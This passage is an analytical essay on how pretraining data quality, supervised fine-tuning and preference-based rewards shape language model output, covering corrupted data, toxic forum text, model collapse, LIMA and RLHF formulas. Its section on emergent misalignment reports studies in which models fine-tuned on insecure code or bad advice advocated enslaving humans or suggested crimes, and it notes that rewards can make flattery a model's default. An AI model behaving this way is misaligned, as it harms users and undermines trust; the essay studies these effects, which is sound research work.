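Researchers trained small language models on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text, at seven quality levels from 1 down to 0.5. In each corrupted document, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. The best fit had $\beta \approx 0.396$ and $\gamma \approx 0.401$.

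Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models are robust to moderate corruption, because $\gamma$ is well below 1. But $\beta$ is also well below 1, so extra text reduces the loss slowly too. To keep the loss constant when quality falls, a developer has to multiply the amount of text by $Q^{-\gamma/\beta}$. Here $\gamma/\beta$ is almost 1, so a collection in which half the documents are corrupted is about as useful as a clean collection half its size, and the corrupted documents add almost nothing. In a similar experiment on translation, where corruption blanked out half the tokens in a sentence pair, the ratio was about 0.7, so corrupting half of that text could be offset with about 1.6 times as much text instead of twice as much.

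The fitted formula also implies that corrupted documents do less damage as the amount of text grows. Corrupting half of the documents raises the loss from 4.42 to 4.73 with 100 million tokens, but only from 3.60 to 3.65 with 10 billion. If a model matched the average quality of its text, adding more text of the same quality wouldn't reduce the damage.

Random tokens are probably the easiest kind of bad text for a model to ignore. They resemble the random errors in Krestnikov's experiments more than his false rules, which training did not filter out. A web page that confidently repeats a medical myth is more like a false rule. The experiments also used only one model size per task, so they don't test the claim that better text can make up for a smaller model.

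Even if clean text is more useful for training, a strict filter can leave too little of it. A developer using only FineWeb-Edu would have to repeat it more than 11 times to train on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 8B did. Subramanyam and colleagues cite work by Goyal and colleagues showing that reusing a small clean collection brings diminishing returns, so the best filter depends on how much training a developer can do. *SmolLM2* combined FineWeb-Edu with the DCLM text, which gave 5.1 trillion tokens. Very strict filters can also make text too specialised. When Nait Saada and colleagues used mathematical web pages as the filter's examples of good text, scores on the science questions dropped at the strictest settings.

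### Labelling instead of deleting

A developer who deletes bad text also loses whatever else was in it. The developer can instead keep the text and label it, for example by putting "This is a toxic post" at the top of an abusive message.

Under the mixture formula, a model can learn from such a message without imitating it. The label becomes part of the context, so training on the message mainly raises the probability of abuse in contexts that carry the same label. The message can still teach the model spelling, facts and what abuse looks like. After training, the developer starts each prompt with "This is a non-toxic post".

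Suppose that 30% of the posts on a forum are abusive, and that posts are labelled "polite" or "abusive" with 90% accuracy. A model that perfectly imitated the unlabelled posts would write an abusive post 30% of the time. If it instead learned from the same posts with their labels, it could be prompted with the "polite" label. Of all posts, 63% are polite and labelled "polite", and 3% are abusive but labelled "polite", so the prompted model would write an abusive post in 3 cases out of 66, or about 5% of the time.

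Labels can also help a model retain useful text, as the source token did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk biographies.

In practice, the results are mixed. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried two labelling methods from Prabhumoye and colleagues (2023). One puts a numerical toxicity score before each text, and the other puts a short sentence like the one above. An automated system rated the toxicity of the models' writing from 0 to 100. On the ToxiGen test prompts, a model trained on clean web text without labels scored 41.4, and the two labelling methods reduced this to 22.0 and 19.0. On a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts, they reduced it only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. A prompt that strongly suggests abuse can outweigh a label, but that doesn't explain why the two tests differ so much. Both methods also made the model slightly worse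 at predicting ordinary web text.

### When toxic text helps

In their main experiment, Li, Chen and colleagues went further and added toxic text without any labels. They trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, plus text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They kept the amount of clean text the same and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the mix.

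They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's activations during writing, much as Karvonen did with his skill vector. The table gives toxicity on ToxiGen:

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
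| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

In the first row, more toxic text made the untreated model more toxic, as the popular claim predicts. After every treatment, however, the model trained with 4chan data was less toxic than the other. The 2.6 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because strong steering also did much more damage to that model's ability to predict ordinary text. Weak steering is the better comparison because it did almost no damage to either model.

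The proposed explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in its activations, so rare concepts share directions with others. If a model has seen little abuse, removing the direction for toxicity also removes other concepts. In a toy model trained on artificial sequences, rare patterns became more distinct as their share of the training data increased. The evidence from the larger models is weaker. Probes for toxicity were only about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model trained on the most 4chan text, although they were very accurate in more parts of that model.

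The benefit has limits. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and rose again beyond that. Li, Chen and colleagues also tested the models with 200 prompts designed to produce harmful answers. With strong steering, these attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the model trained with 4chan text and 46% on the one trained without it, a gap small enough to be chance. The models were also small and trained on little text, so the best share for a commercial model could be quite different. Still, the experiment shows that removing the most toxic sources doesn't always produce the least toxic model. The paper cites earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, which found that filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

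### Improving on mostly wrong answers

A model can also produce its own training text, but models repeatedly trained on their own unselected output tend to get worse, a problem known as model collapse. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in theory, very little outside help is enough to prevent this.

Their procedure needs a set of prompts, a checker that can tell whether the model's answer is right, and an outside source of answers, such as people, which may be mostly wrong. Each round works like this:

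1. The current model answers every prompt $k$ times, and the checker keeps a right answer if there is one.
2. The outside source answers the prompts that the model got wrong every time. At least a share $\beta$ of these answers must be right, but nobody has to know which ones.
3. The right answers from the model and all the answers from the outside source join the training set. The outside answers have a fixed total weight of $\alpha$, however many there are.
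4. The next model learns from everything collected so far.

With enough attempts per prompt, the model's error rate on the prompts is very likely to fall to $\varepsilon$ or less after

$$T \ge \frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

rounds. If only 5% of the outside answers are right, and $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, this takes 147 rounds. For 7,000 prompts, the proof also requires about 380 attempts at each prompt in every round.

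The procedure works because right answers accumulate. Each round, the outside source solves at least 5% of the remaining prompts. Once a right answer is in the training set, the next model gives it some of the time, so one of the many attempts is likely to produce it. The checker then adds it again with full weight, and it gradually outweighs the earlier wrong answers.

Two of the theorem's assumptions are demanding: the model has to match its training set perfectly, and the outside source has to get 5% of prompts right even when only the hardest are left. Someone who can solve the easiest 5% of a set of mathematics problems may not be able to solve any of the others. Amin and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that people could correct the model's near misses instead of starting from nothing. The theorem also covers only the prompts in the training set, and it does not help where nobody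 can check the answers reliably, as with novels.

They tried a version of the procedure on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with grade-school mathematics problems and short Python programming tasks. The outside source was a separate copy of the original model, which made a fixed number of attempts spread over the unsolved problems. The table gives accuracy on new problems, after five rounds for the three repeated methods:

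| Training | Mathematics | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Solutions written by people, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| The model's own answers, unchecked | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| The model's own answers, only right ones kept | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Right answers plus the outside source | 44.6% | 32.8% |

In mathematics, the best result came without any solutions written by people. All the training answers came from a model that solved only 22% of the problems before training, so the improvement must have come from checking and selecting the answers. In a harder version of the experiment, half of the outside answers were wrong, and the model still reached 43.8%. On the Python tasks, the harder version scored 31.6%, slightly below the model trained only on its own correct answers. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's most striking case, in which almost all of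 the outside answers are wrong.

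## Fine-tuning on selected examples

The argument's fourth premise is that later training does not change the mediocrity a model gets from its training mix. Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest test of this, because it keeps the next-token loss of pretraining and changes only the text. A few thousand examples can change what a model writes by default.

### How a few examples change the default

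A prompt such as "Write a story" contains almost no cues about the writer, so under the mixture formula the output depends on the weight each kind of writer has before any cues. Fine-tuning can change those weights without teaching the model a new way of writing.

An ideal learner that treated all the fine-tuning examples as the work of one unknown writer would use each example like another cue in the prompt. If it starts by giving careful experts a weight of 1% and each example doubles their odds, their weight reaches 56% after seven examples and over 99% after 14. Real training makes many small adjustments instead of calculating odds, so these numbers only illustrate why choosing a way of writing can take far less text than learning one.

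*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) reports something like this choice. The researchers gave models 15 tasks, such as picking a random digit or rolling a die, and introduced each task with 100 different openings, some playful and some formal. The base versions of two open models gave very different answers depending on the opening. For example, one opening produced mostly 7s, while another favoured 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the opening made almost no difference, and the answers closely followed a distribution the base model had already produced for one of the openings.

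Samanta and colleagues looked for the closest match among 100 distributions, so they were bound to find some resemblance. They could not identify a match in the base model for open-ended tasks, such as naming a random colour. The loss of sensitivity to the opening is the firmer result. It is also a drawback, because users have less control over a model that responds less to cues.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

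In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use when responding to users. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on just 1,000 prompt-answer pairs, about 750,000 tokens. They selected 750 of the pairs from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves.

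Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also tended to beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples. In a separate test, a smaller model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples filtered for quality and style was rated half a point higher on average, on a six-point scale, than one trained on unfiltered examples. Adding more examples of the same kind had little effect on the ratings.

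The experiment shows that 1,000 good examples can turn a base model into a decent assistant, but it is weaker evidence about where the model's knowledge comes from. The crowd workers chose the answers they preferred, which doesn't measure what a model knows. A little fine-tuning could also be enough to teach a style even if more would teach new content. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) describes later work that found much of the difference between base and post-trained models in stylistic tokens, but argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial.

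Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts, as it did when GPT-2 learned invented ones in experiments by Abreu and colleagues. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes another case, in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training contained no examples of this. The fact about Pangolin was new to the model, but it must have learned German before fine-tuning.

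Marks and colleagues extend the idea of selection from formats to characters. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a base model can simulate, the Assistant. Each training example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. This would explain a result they cite, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names also claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains. The account could also fit many results after the fact, so experiments that change one thing at a time are the best test.

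### Imitating one good author

The best evidence that fine-tuning can improve quality comes from literary writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. They paid the writers $75 for each passage of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed content outline. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

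For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained the model to write each passage from its description. They left out the original passages that they had based the test on.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and the writers never judged their own work. This table gives the approximate share of comparisons that the AI passage won:

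| | Expert readers, style | Expert readers, quality | General readers, style | General readers, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which make the differences sound larger than win rates would. For expert readers judging style, the odds of choosing the AI passage were 8.16 times the odds of choosing the human one. Since $(0.74/0.26)^2 \approx 8.1$, the AI passage won about three comparisons in four. The top row of the table gives win rates converted in the same way from the odds ratios for prompted models.

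Fine-tuning reversed the experts' judgement on both questions. On quality, they preferred the fine-tuned models' writing only modestly, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 63%, but they had chosen the prompted models' writing only about a quarter of the time. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The gains from fine-tuning had almost no relation to how much the author had written. The median cost of fine-tuning was $81 per author, for about 3 million tokens of data.

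The prompted GPT-4o and the fine-tuned copies had the same pretraining, so the mediocrity of internet prose can't explain why the prompted version did worse. But the two conditions also differed in other ways. The prompted passages came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came from one model and covered 30. Fine-tuning also gave the model thousands of practice runs on the exact task being tested, whereas the human writers had 20 samples to study.

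The human writers were also imitating someone else, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would compare with people writing in their own styles. A 450-word passage tests style more than plot, and general readers barely agreed with one another about quality. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models are inherently mediocre. The fine-tuned models still imitated their training data, which now came from one very good writer.

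### A narrow set of bad examples

A small set of examples can also make a model's behavior worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and advocated enslaving humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

The controls suggest that flawed code alone was not enough to cause the broad effect. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues saw no such effect after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. Marks and colleagues report that the effect disappears if the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. The persona account predicts this difference, even though the code is much the same, because someone who secretly puts flaws into another person's program is probably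 untrustworthy, while someone who writes flawed code on request is only being helpful.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 generated questions in each. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance, its suggestions for making money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct answers to the same questions did not cause misalignment. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much, so the cause can't simply be that fine-tuning weakens safety training.

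*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. An AI judge classed between 17% and 35% of the answers as misaligned. After fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields, the rate was never above 0.4%, or one answer in 240. These rates come from eight chosen questions, so they don't measure how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

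The harmful sets were small, but they contained only bad answers. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, the degree of misalignment depended on the fraction that was incorrect. They also made a model misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then fully suppressed the misalignment by fine-tuning it further on just 200 benign examples.

The bad character seems to come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues separated models' activations into features and found one that was active in every misaligned model they examined. Marks and colleagues note that this feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma 3 27B. Strengthening that feature in a version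 fine-tuned on good advice raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, well above the rate that any harmful fine-tuning had produced.

Models do learn from text about villains, but more of it may not be enough to make a model behave like one. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found stories of villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. A plausible reason, based on the persona account, is that a story about a villain is poor evidence of how the Assistant behaves, while a harmful answer to a user is good evidence. The phrasing of model-written text might also matter, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

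A change of character may not be the full explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model's handling of personas also breaks down. The results from Vetter and colleagues are compatible with some general damage of this kind. In all 12 combinations of model and field, harmful fine-tuning produced more incoherent answers than benign fine-tuning, up to 18% of all answers.

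### Too uniform or too varied

Fine-tuning also affects how much a model's answers vary. Xie and Xie considered reduced variation inevitable, but Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that models can err in either direction. Their measure is the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For a target distribution $p$ and a model's distribution $q$,

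$$C(p) = \sum_a p(a)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

A ratio $R$ above 1 means the model's answers are too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means they are too varied. With the earlier shares of 55%, 30% and 15%, two writers agree with probability 0.415. A model that gives A 90% of the time and each of the other two answers 5% of the time has a ratio of about 2. A model that gives all three equally often has a ratio of 0.8.

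Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{D(p\,\|\,q)},$$

where $D$ is the part of the cross-entropy loss that training can reduce. As fine-tuning brings $D$ toward zero, the variety of the model's answers has to approach that of the data. The limit is loose until the fit is very good, since a $D$ of 0.01 still allows a gap of 0.1.

Fine-tuning on too few examples can make the match worse. Suppose two answers are equally common, so that $C(p)$ is 0.5. If a small sample leaves the model favouring one answer 60/40, and either answer is equally likely to be the favoured one, the model's probabilities are right on average across samples, but $C(q)$ is 0.52. Random errors therefore tend to make a model's answers too uniform, though a model that starts out spreading its probability too widely can still end up with answers that are too varied.

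They tested this on four small post-trained models with three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt contained a description of a demographic group and a survey question, and the researchers compared the model's probabilities with the answers of real people in that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The median ratio for the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning raised it to 2.22 on the General Social Survey. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey.

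The researchers also used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Because complete programs are almost never identical, the researchers measured how similar they were in structure. Before fine-tuning, two models were too uniform and two were too varied, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning moved all four ratios toward 1.

A ratio of 1 doesn't mean the answers are right, or even that they match. A model that gave A, B and C in shares of 15%, 30% and 55% would have a ratio of 1 while getting the most common answer wrong. The result also depends on which examples a developer selects. Fine-tuning on varied human answers should make a model's answers varied, while fine-tuning on a single house style should make them uniform. That may be why fine-tuning made the random choices in Samanta's experiment so alike.

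### The lighthouse keeper

Some stock features of AI writing are rare in every kind of text a model learned from. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using simple prompts such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words. About half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

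Hamilton and Mimno then looked for the source of these words in the public training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. The table shows how often three of them occur per million words:

| Word | Stories by the four models | Recent novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Stories in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
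| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The two names are much more common in the post-training stories than in novels or pretraining data, so they probably come from post-training. But only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, just under 4%, contained any of the 11 words. Fan fiction and other genres were far more common. The model's default story therefore wasn't the most common kind in either its pretraining or post-training data.

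*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno's work as a complete trace from a pattern to its source documents, which is too strong. Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain the model without the 3,053 stories, and they write that prevalence in the training data cannot explain the pattern. Their 11 words also include "mayor" and "baker", which are more common than "lighthouse" in the post-training stories, so many of the 3,053 may not involve lighthouses. They could examine the training data of only one of the four models.

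Part of the puzzle may come from including fan fiction when calculating the 4% share. People who ask for fan fiction name the characters, so those stories have little bearing on what a model should write when the prompt gives no details. Among replies to such prompts, the share of Elias stories could be much higher. Hamilton and Mimno suggest instead that post-training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which would leave gentle, generic stories as the safe choice. The 11 words appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning, so the later stages may have strengthened the pattern.

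Removing the stories might also just replace one favourite with another. Mozo Quesada and colleagues told 20 models to avoid 20 overused names. On average, this cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to about 2%, but new favourites appeared. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before the ban, but with it, the model named 78 of them Zorvath in about 200 stories.

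## Rewards based on human preferences

Supervised fine-tuning needs people to write or find good answers, while a preference reward only needs them to pick the better of two, which is usually easier. A preference reward could therefore help a model write much better answers than the typical text in its training mix. But critics blame these rewards for bland AI prose. The American Greatness article, for example, complained that hired raters reward a model for playing safe. Both views are plausible because, under the same formula, a reward can make a rare answer the usual one or make the most common answer even more common.

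### From choices to a reward

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, describe the standard method. Developers take a model that has had supervised fine-tuning and give it a prompt, such as "Please suggest a drink." The model produces two answers, perhaps coffee and tea, and a person picks the better one. From many such choices, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ that satisfies

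$$P(\text{a rater prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}.$$

Only the difference between two answers' scores matters. If a share $w$ of raters prefer the first answer, the difference is $\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$, which is 0.04 when 51% prefer it, 1.1 at 75%, and 4.6 at 99%.

Reinforcement learning comes next, with scores from the reward model. Nobody has to read the answers, so the language model may drift toward text that the reward model overrates. To limit this, developers add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model's probabilities $p_0$. Training then maximises

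$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) - \beta\, D(p \,\|\, p_0),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are, as it did in the cross-entropy loss, and $\beta$ sets the size of the charge. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs themselves without a separate reward model. In theory it has the same optimum.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

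The distribution that maximises this objective is

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute the formula into the objective, which becomes $\beta \ln Z - \beta D(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term is fixed, and the second is zero only when $p$ equals $p^*$.

Suppose the starting model gives one answer 1% of the time, and all the other answers have the same lower score. The odds of that answer are 1 to 99, and training on the reward multiplies them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the answer's advantage in score over the others. An advantage of $4.6\beta$ multiplies the odds by 99, so the answer's share rises to 50%. With an advantage of $7\beta$, the share rises to about 92%. Even an answer that starts at one in a million reaches 50% with an advantage of $13.8\beta$.

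The next table shows how the final share of an answer that starts at 1% depends on the percentage of raters who would choose it over any other answer.

| Raters who prefer the rare answer | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| 75% | 2.9% | 8.3% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 45% | practically 100% |
| 99% | 50% | 99% | practically 100% |

With a weak penalty, if three in four raters prefer an answer that hardly anyone writes, the model will almost always give that answer. This contradicts the argument's fourth premise, that later training doesn't change what a model learns from its mix of data. But the result depends on what raters like, so if most of them prefer flattery to a correction, flattery becomes the usual answer.

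Training may also fall short of the ideal that the formula describes, because the model has to produce an answer before the reward can reinforce it. It will rarely produce a one-in-a-million answer.

Whether training favors a better answer or a more common one depends on $\beta$. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) simulated a case with two good answers. One scored 0.75 and the other 1.0, but the starting model gave the first about 6.7 times as often. The formula predicts that they become equally likely at $\beta = 0.132$. In the simulation, the common answer was more likely at $\beta = 0.15$, and the better one was more likely at $\beta = 0.10$.

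GX-Chen and colleagues describe a $\beta$ of 0.001 as common. If two answers start out equally likely, a score difference of only 0.1 then makes one about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the same formula that every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability of $10^{-43}$ is zero in practice.

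### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour text that sounds familiar. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_0(y),$$

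where $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is, and $\alpha$ is how much raters care about familiarity. The starting model's own probability serves as the measure of familiarity. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose three answers are equally good and have shares of 55%, 30% and 15%. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, training squares the shares and rescales them, so they become 73%, 22% and 5%. A temperature of 0.5 had the same effect in the earlier table, but here training changes the model itself. The bias also means that a rare answer has to be better than before to become as likely as a common one. If an answer starts at 1% and the only alternative has 99%, it needs a true advantage of $9.2\beta$ to become equally likely, twice as much as without the bias.

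To test for the bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and computed each answer's probability under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65, with standard errors of about 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference in log probability to one above it raised an answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

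Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer is probably more predictable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, so part of $\alpha$ may reflect good judgement by the raters.

The amount of narrowing that an $\alpha$ of 0.57 would cause is also hard to estimate. The researchers estimated $\alpha$ from the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If every answer is 100 tokens long, 0.57 per token corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. The exponent $1+\alpha/\beta$ would then be 1.06 at $\beta = 0.1$, 1.57 at 0.01 and 6.7 at 0.001. The same raters could therefore reduce variety drastically or hardly at all, depending on the penalty $\beta$.

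A second test covered five smaller base models and four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, but this test did not control for quality. The pattern was weakest in a set of summaries judged by people, at 51.6% to 56.4%, and stronger in a set judged by GPT-4, at 57.5% to 60.2%. The preference for probable text is therefore not limited to people, although GPT-4 may have acquired it from human raters during training.

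Collecting more choices from raters wouldn't remove typicality bias. As Skobelev and colleagues note, a reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would learn this bias too. The bias comes from the data, and the training objective only amplifies it.

### Asking for several answers at once

If preference training has concentrated a model's probabilities without erasing what it learned earlier, a different prompt might restore the variety. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a joke about coffee all produced the same one, about a coffee that filed a police report because it "got mugged". The researchers then asked for five jokes in one reply, each with its probability. They reasoned that a request for one joke tends to return the same most likely joke, while the most likely list of five contains several different ones.

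They compared methods on poems, stories and jokes, using models including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scores measure how much the answers differ in meaning, with a maximum of 100.

| Prompt | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list produced most of the gain, 59% for stories and 89% for jokes. An AI judge rated answers about one to three points lower in quality when the prompt asked for a list with probabilities than when it asked for a single answer. Human raters also found the answers with probabilities more varied than those from either of the other prompts, though for jokes the difference from a plain list was small.

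The researchers also tracked the diversity of output from Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, through post-training. The base model scored 22.5. After DPO, single requests scored only 5.3, but requests that also asked for probabilities scored about 15, two thirds of the base model's score. This suggests that the model still had much of the variety that seemed lost.

Asking a model to state a probability for each answer helps recover the shares in the training mix. In what they describe as a toy task, the researchers asked models to name a US state. A plain list gave each state equal weight, but with stated probabilities, GPT-4.1's answers were much closer to an estimate of how often each state appears in pretraining text. The distance $D$ from that estimate was 0.54 with single requests, 0.44 with a plain list and 0.14 with probabilities.

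*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), an independent comparison, reports that the method did about as well as simply asking for all possible answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them within 100 responses when asked for all of them, and 78% with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*. Much of that gap seems to come from the format of the prompt. When the format was the same, also asking for probabilities lowered coverage by about six points in one format and raised it by one in the other.

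### Raters who disagree

Even trained raters often disagree. Xiao and colleagues cite two early projects with disagreement rates of 37% and 23%. Standard practice is to pool everyone's choices and fit one score to each answer. A 60/40 split then puts the majority's answer 0.4 ahead, whether everyone was nearly indifferent or two groups felt strongly in opposite directions. If a language model is trained on these scores with $\beta = 0.1$, two answers that started out equally likely would end up with probabilities of 98% and 2%.

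*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as which group a rater belongs to. Leaving it out can even produce a reward that favours the minority's choice. Suppose that 55% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to B, but all raters prefer B to C, and 45% rank A last. If developers collect equal numbers of choices for each pair and fit one score per answer, B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do.

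In this example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the favourite of most raters and the last choice of the rest. So pooling can favour an answer that nobody dislikes much, which may be one source of blandness. It may also be a reasonable compromise if the model has to give everyone the same answer.

Everyone in this example chose honestly, so the problem is how developers turn the choices into a reward. Collecting more choices from the same mixture of people would only make the estimate of the pooled score more precise. Developers could instead record who made each choice, or learn separate rewards for different groups. Xiao and colleagues cite Chakraborty and colleagues' argument that no single reward can represent people whose preferences differ.

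### Faults of the objective

Xiao and colleagues argue that standard training would exaggerate the majority's preference even if raters did not favour familiar text and the reward model had learned their preferences exactly. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to another and there is no KL penalty, a model maximises its average score by giving the preferred answer every time.

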